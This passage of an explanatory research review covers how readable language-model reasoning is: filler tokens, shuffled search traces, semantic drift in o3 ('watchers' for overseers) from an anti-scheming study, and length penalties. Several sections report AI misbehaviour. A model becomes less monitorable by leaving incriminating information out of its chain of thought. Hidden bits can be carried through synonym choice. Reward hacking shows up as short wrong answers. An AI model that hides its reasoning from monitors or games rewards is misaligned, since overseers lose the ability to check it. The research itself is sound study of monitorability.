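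Opus 4.5 may work differently. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question added only 1.6. At each position, a model can use only the text that came earlier, so it can't use filler placed before the question to work on the answer. The results are therefore consistent with filler providing extra computation, although putting it after the question also moves the answer further from the question.

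### Filler before and after reinforcement learning

If filler raises accuracy, as it did for Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning should make it more common, even if it looks meaningless.

Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication for 114 steps and let it choose its own filler. Accuracy without filler or solved examples rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. When they then tested the trained model on 10,000 problems, it scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when they supplied random numbers, and 73.30% when it wrote the random numbers itself. Neither gain over no filler was statistically significant.

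Before training, random numbers raised the model's accuracy by a few points in some tests with ten solved examples. After training, the model could apparently do as well without them. However, that test covered only one kind of filler. In other comparisons after training, counting still raised accuracy by 2.0 points and dots by 1.7. Lorem ipsum, a standard dummy text, raised accuracy by 3.5 points before training but lowered it by 1.6 afterwards.

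The training also differed from ordinary GRPO in that only the answer tokens received an advantage, so it did not directly make any filler more or less likely. It could still change the filler indirectly, because the same weights produce both the filler and the answer. A model can develop a strong habit of writing particular tokens while gaining very little from them. In a multiplication run where the solved examples contained a mixture of fillers, the model settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits after about 30 steps, but this raised the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts by only about one percentage point compared with using no filler.

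Fine-tuning Qwen3-235B on filler written by Opus 4.5 didn't teach it to benefit from filler either. The model learned to reproduce the filler and its accuracy improved, but it improved just as much when the model answered without filler.

All of these tests compare using filler to using no reasoning. The gains from filler are small compared with those from written reasoning on the same problems. A reasoning model that starts writing gibberish already has thousands of tokens in which to compute, so a few more may help it much less than they helped Opus 4.5.

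### Reasoning about the wrong maze

Text can also be well formed but have nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of the steps the standard search algorithm A* took to solve it, and the correct path. For a second set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces so that each maze had the trace from a different maze.

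The shuffled traces worked at least as well. The table shows the percentage of new mazes that each model solved before and after 140 steps of GRPO, with each model tested on the type of maze it was trained on:

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops: before → after | Mazes with random walls: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 → 89.6 | 56.2 → 89.1 |
| From another maze | 83.3 → 99.5 | 89.1 → 98.5 |

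A model trained only on paths, without traces, solved 10.0% of the mazes without loops. None of the traces from the shuffled models was a valid search of the given maze. Reinforcement learning didn't reliably improve the reasoning even in models trained on correct traces. For mazes with random walls, the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4% as accuracy rose.

In a smaller experiment, accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled some of the training traces, then recovered as they shuffled more. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model trained on correct traces learns to rely on them, so a mistake in the trace can make the path wrong, while a model trained on shuffled traces learns to ignore their content. A model trained on a mixture may learn neither behavior reliably.

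The results with shuffled traces are strong evidence that reasoning text can raise accuracy without being about the problem. They don't show that gibberish can do the same, because the shuffled traces were orderly descriptions of a maze search, and the models learned them from a huge number of examples instead of developing them through reinforcement learning. The results also don't show whether the trained models still needed the traces. Briefly training the models to answer immediately, then testing them that way, would help settle this.

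Longer traces didn't reliably contain more useful work either. When the researchers gave a model 100 open grids with no maze to solve, it found a path in only five, and it often kept writing until it passed the 32,000-token limit. The grids were trivially easy but unlike anything in its training, so the long traces reflected unfamiliarity rather than difficulty. Unfamiliarity could also explain Jose's finding that illegibility rises on harder questions.

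### What a decisive test would compare

The best way to test whether a model needs its gibberish is to retrain it without the gibberish. Researchers could collect many chains of thought from a model such as QwQ and make several versions of each, all with the legible reasoning intact. One version would keep the odd passages, another would delete them, and others would replace them with equally long runs of dots or with odd passages from a different question. Researchers would then train a separate copy of the original model on each version and test each copy on new questions, letting it reason in the style it had learned.

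The explanations predict different results compared with the copy that kept the odd passages:

| Role of the odd text | Deleted | Replaced with dots | Replaced with other odd text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores information | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Gives room to compute | Worse | About the same | About the same |
| Refreshes the context | Worse | Possibly worse | About the same |
| Does nothing | About the same | About the same | About the same |

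Retraining removes the main flaw of the truncation test, because each copy adapts to its own kind of reasoning. The copies need to start from the model that wrote the gibberish, because a different model might learn to imitate the text without learning to use it, as happened when Qwen3-235B copied filler from Opus 4.5.

Choosing what to delete would be difficult. A grader might mistake a meaningful word, such as o3's "watchers", for gibberish and delete it, and any resulting drop in performance would make the real gibberish seem useful. The researchers would also need to delete random legible passages of the same length, to see how much deleting any text hurts performance.

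Even if the copy without gibberish did just as well, the original model might still have been using the odd text, because the copy could have learned another way to do the same work. To check the original model, researchers could stop its responses just before the gibberish begins and continue each one many times, with and without the odd passage. To test context refresh, they could pick responses that were stuck in a loop and insert unrelated text into half of them. If nonsense helps a model escape the loop, that half should reach the right answer more often.

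## Does reinforcement learning make reasoning unreadable by default?

An outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't favour readable reasoning. Researchers disagree about how this affects the text. "By default" here means training on outcomes alone, with nothing added to keep the chain of thought legible, such as fine-tuning on clear examples or a grader that reads the reasoning. Few large models seem to be trained that way, and developers rarely describe their methods in full. Much of the argument therefore concerns one model, OpenAI's o3.

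### The vocabulary of o3

The main source on o3's reasoning is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo had access to o3's full chains of thought for the study, as OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains. Some of that text was very strange, such as a passage reproduced by 1a3orn in which o3 writes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few such words more than ten times.

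The study compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary text. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions, and 6,943 times as common on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The ratios are so large partly because the word is rare in ordinary text. If it makes up one in a million words there, 8,344 times that rate is about one word in 120, which is still far more often than its usual meaning would explain.

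In forum comments, 1a3orn first suspected that the published excerpts were one-in-a-thousand oddities. After another commenter pointed to the word frequencies, 1a3orn accepted that the odd words were very common, but maintained that researchers had chosen the most striking excerpts to publish.

The word "marinade" was slightly more common in o3's reasoning on the science questions than on the alignment tests. If o3 were using odd words to conceal its plans, it should use them more on alignment tests, where a person is more likely to be checking. 1a3orn takes this as evidence against concealment, unless o3 had learned to disguise its text everywhere.

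Some of the vocabulary is easy to learn, such as "watchers" for human overseers. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that "fudge" and "cunning" were linked to breaking rules. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadow", often appeared in cryptic phrases like "disclaim illusions" and changed meaning from one use to the next, so a glossary would not help a reader understand them.

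### Words that changed during training

Semantic drift is a change in what a word means over time. The best evidence of semantic drift in o3 comes from a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They examined versions of the model saved before any safety training, during capabilities training, which is the reinforcement learning meant to make it better at difficult tasks.

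The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in that stage. Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the scenario in the prompt, such as a grader or overseer. For instance, a model playing a company's data clerk might write "scoreboard" to mean whatever it thinks will score its response. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms, whereas words such as "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out in a simple comparison with web text.

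Some of this increase probably reflects a change of subject rather than semantic drift, because the model was writing more about how its work would be graded. The word "reward" showed the same pattern in their analysis, and it can refer to a training reward without any change of meaning. The evidence for drift is stronger for "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which few people would use for a grader or an overseer.

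A clearer example is the model's use of "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. Across five test scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

Some of the stranger words also appeared before safety training. One transcript from late in the capabilities stage includes a concern that someone "can inspect vantage of conversation". Another has "(makes illusions)" in the middle of a sentence about reward. Both passages are awkward, but a reader can mostly follow them.

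Semantic drift may occur because the new usage helps the model reason, in which case removing the new terms should hurt its performance considerably. Or the language may be drifting for no particular reason, as Biddulph suggested. 1a3orn lists both possibilities among the causes of strange reasoning. Jose found almost no correlation between legibility and correctness in QwQ, which is evidence against a large benefit from the new usage, at least in that model.

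A model also may not need a private code. One commenter on 1a3orn's list noted that choosing among eight near-synonyms, such as a "firm", "robust" or "sound" plan, could carry three bits of hidden information. 1a3orn replied that these words already differ in meaning, so a model could record such a distinction in English.

1a3orn's third suggestion is that two learned habits clash when a question is unusual, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. This may explain some isolated breakdowns. But it predicts no large increase in odd language over training, so it fits poorly with the growing use of "watchers" and "scoreboard".

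### What safety training added

Schoen attributed o3's loops to its later safety training, but argued in forum comments in 2026 that the odd vocabulary has a different origin. In Schoen's view, meanings drift by default when developers train on outcomes. The evidence is transcripts from before safety training, which contain the new terminology but not the extreme repetition.

Deliberative alignment, an OpenAI safety method, teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. It combines reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, including their reasoning. OpenAI reports that models given an anti-scheming version of this training quoted and applied the rules in their reasoning.

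Nobody in the discussion explained why such training would produce loops, and Schoen had not expected it to. Perhaps some of the example reasoning contained short repetitions, which the model learned to imitate and then extended. Testing that would require OpenAI's training data.

If Schoen is right, o3's loops show that training directly on reasoning text can make it less readable, even when the examples are meant to teach careful reasoning. This also complicates OpenAI's position that reading a model's thoughts works only if the chain of thought is free of optimisation pressure. Fine-tuning a model to reason about rules also puts pressure on the text, although it differs from rewarding thoughts that look good.

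### Is o3 typical?

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn replied that o3 is an outlier. Their case also rests on forum comments, and largely on their own reading of transcripts. nostalgebraist finds o3's reasoning much stranger than that of any other developer's model, even in the samples from before safety training. The comparison includes Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models, some of which are more capable than o3 and were probably trained with more reinforcement learning. If outcome rewards alone led to text like o3's, at least one other developer following a simple recipe should have ended up with something similar.

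nostalgebraist doesn't claim that models keep to plain English by default. The claim is that current training leaves the style of the reasoning largely open, so it depends on details such as the text the model had learned to write before reinforcement learning began.

1a3orn puts more weight on inheritance. Developers often train a model on selected text after its general language training and before reinforcement learning, and that text can include an earlier model's reasoning. If the earlier model wrote "marinade" in odd places, its successor will probably do so too. 1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models on o3's reasoning. Their odd vocabulary would then not be independent evidence of drift, and counting each model separately would exaggerate how often drift occurs.

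The GPT-5 transcripts support some kind of inheritance. An excerpt from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 contains the line "Ear illusions", and forum participants have also found "marinade" and "overshadow" in GPT-5's reasoning. Two separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same unusual words by chance. The models may have learned them from shared traces, or started from the same base model, as one commenter suggested. Either would make o3 and GPT-5 related cases.

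But inheritance can't explain where the words first came from. o3's terms became more common during its own capabilities training, whatever text it started with. 1a3orn also argues that a few new terms fall well short of a new language. Schoen agrees but says a monitor can misread reasoning whose vocabulary has shifted, even if the grammar is still English.

Schoen and nostalgebraist both think the extreme loops probably serve no useful purpose and did not come from the capabilities training, and they agree that o3's vocabulary was odd before safety training. Their remaining disagreement is about whether other models would develop similar vocabulary if developers did nothing to prevent it.

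### What outcome training allows

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approached the question with proofs and a small experiment. They define the language drift of a policy $\pi$ as its distance from human language:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P^{\text{HL}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $P^{\text{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. Nobody can calculate $P^{\text{HL}}$, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed.

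The first proof shows that drift from human language has no upper limit under RLVR. It represents a training run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls. In one such series, every model gives each answer with the same probability, but one ordinary way of writing the reasoning becomes ever less likely. The expected reward stays constant while the distance from human language grows without limit.

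Supervised fine-tuning does limit how far a model can move from a fixed set of examples, because a model that keeps fitting them must keep giving them a reasonable probability. But the limit depends on the examples and can be large. If they contain unreadable text, the model will learn to write it, so this proof is compatible with Schoen's account of o3's safety training.

Both results describe what can happen under a training method, not what usually happens. In practice, training changes a starting model in small steps, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to that model. They accept that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself.

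Their third theorem is more ambitious. It states that limiting drift always limits the highest reward a model can reach, from which they conclude that readable reasoning may have to give way as models improve. The theorem is valid under their definition, but the definition counts more than unreadable text as drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model answers correctly more often while writing only reasoning that a person would write for the same answer. Its drift is

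$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

where $q$ is the model's accuracy. The table compares such models with one that answers like a person half the time and writes gibberish the other half:

| Model | Drift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning, 99% accurate | 0.14 |
| Ordinary reasoning, 99.9% accurate | 0.37 |
| Ordinary reasoning, 99.9999% accurate | 1.06 |
| Gibberish in half of all responses | 0.69 |

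By this measure, a nearly perfect model that writes plain English can drift further than one that writes gibberish half the time. The theorem therefore shows that a model must differ from people to make fewer mistakes than they do, but not that it must become harder to read.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model kept human reasoning but gave correct answers on a problem that people usually get wrong, it would have to attach those answers to faulty reasoning, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead write the correct reasoning that people rarely produce. That would count as drift under the definition, although a reader could still follow it.

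### A test on small models

Their experiment tests the more specific idea that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. If a base model can already solve the problems, reinforcement learning only needs to make its existing behaviour more reliable. Otherwise, the model has to find new behaviour, which may bring new ways of writing.

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each model, they did five training runs with reinforcement learning, using DAPO, and five with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They measured legibility by how often three other small models could guess the answer the original model went on to give after reading only part of its chain of thought. They cut each chain at ten points and showed the guessing models the text before the cut, without the question.

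In the table, accuracy is in percent, and a negative legibility difference means that the text was less legible after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning:

| Model | Correct first or last answer before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 |

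The first column counts both answers because the untrained models often kept writing new questions after answering the first one. Only the last answer earned a reward, so Qwen could gain a lot just by learning to stop. The legibility differences hardly changed when Sullivan and Koller compared versions of each model with similar accuracy.

This fits their hypothesis, but the evidence comes from only three models and one dataset, and Qwen's result could differ for several reasons other than novelty. The fine-tuned models had also learned from tidy worked solutions, so the comparison can't show whether reinforcement learning made the text worse or fine-tuning made it better.

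The guessing test doesn't measure legibility alone either. It gives a low score to a clear solution that leaves the decisive calculation until the last line, and a high score to one that states the answer early and then adds padding. Sullivan and Koller report examples of unusual wording in the Llama and Gemma runs, but acknowledge that the drift doesn't approach the illegibility of some large models.

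Sullivan and Koller also tested whether models trained in the same way could follow one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the models trained by reinforcement learning did this less well than the fine-tuned models. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run's language drifted in its own direction, as it would if the changes were random. However, the fine-tuned models had an advantage because they had all learned to imitate the same solutions. But in the high-temperature experiments described earlier, the same odd tokens appeared in runs with different random seeds, so the starting model can also influence the drift.

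### DeepSeek, OpenAI and Claude models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known large model trained in something close to the default way, since it was not fine-tuned on readable reasoning before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that its reasoning had "poor readability and language mixing", especially switches between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on readable examples before reinforcement learning and added a reward for keeping to one language.

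Schoen takes R1-Zero as evidence that reasoning drifts away from readable text by default, and attributes R1's better readability to the extra measures. nostalgebraist replies that even R1-Zero is easier to read than o3. Both can be right, since reasoning can become less readable without becoming as strange as o3's.

Bad hosting inflated R1's illegibility score in Jose's original results, which put it close to R1-Zero's and suggested that DeepSeek's measures had achieved little. R1's corrected score is about 2.3, much lower than R1-Zero's 4.59. This gap supports Schoen's reading if R1-Zero's score is accurate, but faulty hosting may have affected that score too.

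Words can keep their meaning when a model mixes languages. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people mix languages too. A Chinese word in an English sentence can be clear to someone who reads both.

Later OpenAI models give a mixed picture. The OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card includes a measurement by Apollo Research of how many reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts |
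|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

That is about 55 tokens per 10,000 tokens of reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex and one or two for the others. Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. The increase is evidence against a steady improvement since o3. But the measure doesn't count odd uses of words in Latin script, such as "marinade" and "illusions".

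Claude models have a reputation for readable reasoning. One commenter on *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning was much more readable than that of OpenAI's o1, and suggested that Anthropic may have fine-tuned its models on legible reasoning. The commenter also noted that Anthropic's public interface returns a summary of the Claude 4 models' full thinking. Users who find a later Claude model's reasoning readable may therefore be judging the summary.

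Readers can disagree about whether the same family of models reasons legibly. In comments on 1a3orn's list, Jose counted Grok 4 among the models with illegible reasoning, while nostalgebraist listed Grok among the legible ones. Neither gave a measurement of Grok in those comments.

### Training that outsiders can't see

A model may write clearly because outcome training left its language alone, or because the developer corrected the language at another stage. The finished text looks the same in both cases. A fair comparison would therefore require knowing what each developer did to the reasoning text, and the public record is thin:

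| Model | Training on the reasoning text | Reported legibility |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No readable examples before reinforcement learning | Poor, with mixed languages |
| R1 | Readable examples and a language reward | Mostly readable when hosted properly |
| o3 before safety training | No details published | Odd vocabulary without extreme loops |
| o3 after safety training | Fine-tuning on reasoning about rules, according to Schoen | Odd vocabulary and long loops |
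| Recent Claude models | Reasoning inherited from earlier models, according to forum comments | Mostly readable, sometimes compressed |

The Claude entry matters most because Claude is the usual example of a capable model that still reasons in plain English. In a forum comment summarising Anthropic's disclosures, nostalgebraist wrote that Anthropic had applied reinforcement learning directly to the chain of thought in earlier models and stopped with the Claude 4.5 generation, but still fine-tuned the newer models on reasoning from the older ones. nostalgebraist also mentioned that Anthropic had accidentally let the grader see the chain of thought in some training episodes for several recent models.

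If that summary is accurate, Claude's readable text is weak evidence about what outcome training does on its own. nostalgebraist thinks it supports the idea that a good start matters, because the newer models stayed readable after the direct training ended. Schoen thinks the model family's reasoning has always been under pressure, whether directly, by accident or through inherited text.

nostalgebraist objects that Schoen's position risks becoming impossible to refute. Illegible reasoning would count as evidence for drift, while legible reasoning would only show that the developer had secretly prevented it. The same problem affects the other side, because a "good start" can explain any readable model and a bad one any unreadable model, unless someone knows what the starting text was.

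A developer could test the two views by fine-tuning some copies of one large base model on plain reasoning and others on reasoning like o3's, then training all of them on outcomes alone. If drift is the default, the plain copies should also develop terms that readers misinterpret. If the starting text matters more, the plain copies should stay readable while the others keep their odd vocabulary. The developer would need several runs of each kind to distinguish a general tendency from chance.

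### Reports on newer models

Recent system cards describe Claude's reasoning as getting somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card calls the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5 "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Anthropic also reported some increase in illegible thinking for Claude Sonnet 5, in a passage quoted in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*. The text was occasionally so compressed that it was hard to follow, though it was generally not inscrutable.

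Both models came after the generation in which, according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic stopped training directly on the chain of thought. Schoen's view would predict a gradual loss of readability once that training ends. But pressure to use fewer tokens could also compress the text, and these descriptions don't include a measurement that could be compared with o3 or R1-Zero.

OpenAI reported a different kind of decline for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's across most output lengths. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. It depends on both what the text reveals and how readable it is.

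According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A model can leave out such information while writing clear English, so lower monitorability doesn't imply that its language has drifted. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra was hiding its reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text.

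## What happens when length or unreadable text is penalised

Most of the remedies so far each target a single source of useless text. They include penalties for repeated phrases, averages that don't favour long wrong answers, filters for rare tokens, and edits that end a rollout once it has the answer. Developers also use two more general remedies, penalising the policy for every token it writes and training it to write reasoning that someone else can follow.

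### A price for each token

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a model it deployed in September 2026, gives a recent example of a length penalty. During reinforcement learning, each prompt stated an effort level $b$ between 1 and 100, and the reward for each response included the term

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

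Here $\ell$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, and $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction. The penalty weight $k(b)$ is highest at the lowest effort level, $b_{\min}$, and falls by about 63% each time the effort rises by $\tau$. The software compares a response only with others to the same question at the same effort level, so a careful response is not disadvantaged by comparison with a hasty one from a lower level.

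Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. More than half of that gain came from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% and the average response grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. Accuracy improved little on most of the other benchmarks, although every benchmark used at least twice as many tokens. It rose by 1.3 points on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Jose used, and by 2.6 points on a coding test.

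These figures compare settings of a single trained model, so they can't show what the same training would have produced without a penalty. *ATLAS* (2026) compares training with and without a length penalty for a model that reasons about images. Without the penalty, responses were 43.8% longer on average and no more accurate.

### Why a small charge removes useless text

Under an outcome reward, the expected push on a phrase is $p(1-p)(s_1-s_0)$, where $p$ is the phrase's probability and $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the chances of success with and without it. Suppose the reward also charges $\lambda$ per token, and writing the phrase makes the response $\Delta\ell$ tokens longer on average. The push becomes

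$$p(1-p)\big[(s_1-s_0) - \lambda\,\Delta\ell\big]$$

For useless text, $s_1$ equals $s_0$, so the push is zero without the penalty and negative with it. This is true whether the text first appeared by chance or once helped the model and no longer does. If a penalty shortens responses without lowering accuracy, this shows that the model could do without the removed text, but gives little evidence of how the text arose.

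Like the length bonus described earlier, the charge also affects groups in which every rollout is correct, but it favours the shorter rollouts.

DeepSeek's version stops penalising extra length once the deduction reaches $C_{\max}$. If the cap were 0.5 and the deduction 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a response would reach the cap at 5,000 tokens, and any padding after that would not increase the deduction. DeepSeek acknowledges in its derivation that the marginal penalty is zero beyond the cap.

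### Why useful checking can disappear too

The charge also discourages text that helps, if it helps by less than it costs. DeepSeek's appendix expresses this with $p_x(\ell)$, the probability of solving problem $x$ after $\ell$ tokens of reasoning. The length that earns the most reward, $\ell^*$, satisfies

$$p_x'(\ell^*) = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}$$

The policy does best to stop when the next token would raise its chance of success by less than the penalty for that token. If the benefit of each further token falls exponentially, the best length rises linearly with the effort level, which is why DeepSeek uses an exponential penalty. DeepSeek describes this as a local approximation, and measured lengths may not follow it exactly.

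The earlier example of checking shows what can go wrong. In it, a check corrected 20% of wrong first answers and spoiled 1% of right ones. Suppose each check takes 500 tokens and the charge is 0.0001 per token, so a check costs 0.05:

| Share of first answers that are right | Gain in accuracy from checking | Gain in reward after the charge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.095 | +0.045 |
| 80% | +0.032 | −0.018 |
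| 95% | +0.0005 | −0.0495 |

Without the penalty, training favours checking until about 95% of first answers are right, but the penalty lowers that threshold to about 71%. Between those two levels, the penalty removes checks that would have improved accuracy. When 80% of first answers are right, for example, dropping the check lowers accuracy by 3.2 percentage points.

The problem is worse on questions that the policy can't yet answer. If all the rollouts are wrong, the shortest gets the highest reward, so the policy learns to stop its attempts early. *HMPO* (2026) describes overly short, incorrect responses as a way to hack a naive length penalty, and this is reward hacking in the strict sense.

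The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of decline in a model that predicts search queries. Under a fixed penalty, the model went through a phase of predicting queries directly, with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the model lost its reasoning faster than it could learn to keep its queries tied to the input. According to the report, a short response can mean either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using the input.

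One way to avoid rewarding short wrong answers is to penalise length only in correct ones. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest formula, in which a correct response of length $|o|$ receives a reward of $1-\gamma|o|$ and a wrong one receives 0. This removes the incentive to shorten wrong answers, but it leaves padding in them unpenalised. The coefficient $\gamma$ must also be small, because with $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct response of more than 10,000 tokens would score below a wrong one. The paper notes that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance.

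The penalty can also vary with the difficulty of the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a method that estimates difficulty from the share of correct rollouts and applies a larger penalty to easy questions. That makes sense in the example above, where checking has almost no value once 95% of first answers are right.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems and one shared token budget instead of penalising each token. The reward is the share of problems the model answers correctly. Suppose a model has 8,000 tokens for four problems and would finish them in 6,000. Another 1,000 tokens of padding would not change its reward. But if padding used up the room for the fourth problem, which the model would have solved 80% of the time, the expected reward would fall by $0.8/4 = 0.2$. The method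 therefore discourages neither useful reasoning nor useless text when there is room to spare.

### Which tokens can go

A penalty on the whole response has the same weakness as an outcome reward, because it treats every token alike. Research described in the survey found that standard length penalties suppress essential tokens in long correct responses and reinforce redundant tokens in short ones.

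Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, tried to find the dispensable tokens from the model's own probabilities. For each token, they take the log-probability $\ell_t$, subtract the average for the response, and divide by the standard deviation:

$$\text{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar{\ell}}{\sigma_\ell}$$

A positive score means that the model found the token more predictable than was typical for that response. In one chain of thought, the researchers compared four uses of "Wait":

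| Position of "Wait" | Score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Token 54 | +0.47 | The model found that it had misread something |
| Token 103 | +0.22 | It made a minor correction |
| Token 575 | −3.87 | It hesitated in confusion |
| Token 1,273 | −4.13 | It spent about 700 tokens questioning a step it had already confirmed |

A penalty on the word "Wait" would therefore remove good checks along with bad ones. The table only illustrates this, since it covers four words in one response.

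The researchers then built two versions of GRPO around this score. Both mark the passages with the highest scores as core reasoning and leave the updates for wrong answers unchanged. In responses over a length limit, the first version drops the KL penalty on the remaining tokens and pushes their probabilities down. The second raises the advantages of core tokens in correct responses and lowers those of other tokens once a response is too long. The averages on four mathematics tests were:

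| Model | Tokens: original → first → second version | Accuracy (%): original → first → second version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | 5,890 → 2,023 → 1,806 | 40.7 → 42.3 → 36.3 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4,741 → 1,698 → 1,993 | 59.6 → 56.1 → 55.9 |
| Qwen-4B | 6,132 → 1,886 → 2,026 | 62.4 → 61.0 → 62.3 |
| Phi-Reasoning-4B | 5,515 → 2,919 → 2,992 | 59.6 → 62.0 → 62.6 |
| Qwen-8B | 6,252 → 1,476 → 2,313 | 61.9 → 62.7 → 68.3 |

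The first version removed 76% of Qwen-8B's tokens without reducing its average accuracy. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost about 3.5 points under both versions, so it apparently needed some of the text that training removed.

Zeng and colleagues limited responses to 8,192 tokens in these tests, and the original Qwen-8B averaged 7,737 on AIME, so many of its responses probably ran out of room before they reached an answer. Training the model to write less would then improve its score just by letting it finish, even if the lost reasoning would have been useful under a higher limit. The results therefore don't show that three quarters of the model's reasoning was useless.

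A model's confidence in a token may also be an unreliable guide to whether that token matters. Research described in the survey treats high-entropy tokens, where the model was unsure what to write next, as necessary for reasoning. Zeng and colleagues mostly protect tokens that the model found predictable. The two rules will sometimes protect the same tokens, because a token can be fairly likely even at an uncertain position, but they would often protect different ones.

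The effect of a length penalty depends on which steps it falls on. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared several penalties on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on hard problems such as those in AIME, probably because these problems need many steps. Dividing a total penalty evenly among the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4%. Concentrating the penalty on unimportant steps gave the same accuracy and cut the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486.

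### Does a penalty create a private shorthand?

A model under a length penalty could also save tokens by expressing the same reasoning more briefly. If training pushed this far enough, the model might reason in a compact code that people can't read.

1a3orn looked for signs of such a code in DeepSeek V3.2, a model whose developers had penalised length and language mixing. In the test puzzles, the model had to work out the order of events named after animals. Its reasoning began mostly in complete sentences but became terser as it went on, dropping verbs and the spaces after commas. Forms of "to be" became less common at every sampling temperature 1a3orn tried.

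The model also abbreviated the animals' names, but this didn't reliably save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" take one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. "Cat" and "Ct" both take one. One abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, but only 89 after 1a3orn restored the full words.

A code that training had optimised for length should be shorter than English, but "Dg" takes more tokens than "Dog". 1a3orn's explanation is that the model imitates the notes people write when they work quickly and leave out letters to save keystrokes. A spelling mistake in another example supports this. A model wrote a Chinese phrase with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one. Models don't use keyboards, but people typing Chinese phonetically can easily make this mistake.

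The sample is good evidence that these abbreviations aren't an efficient code. It can't show whether the length penalty caused the terse style, because 1a3orn had no copy of the model trained without the penalty. It also covers mainly one model and one kind of puzzle. A model trained under a stronger penalty, or given harder problems, might behave differently.

The result also doesn't guarantee that terse reasoning will stay readable, because a person's hurried notes can be useless to anyone else even if every word is English. Even if the terseness comes from human notes, a penalty could still make the model use that style more often.

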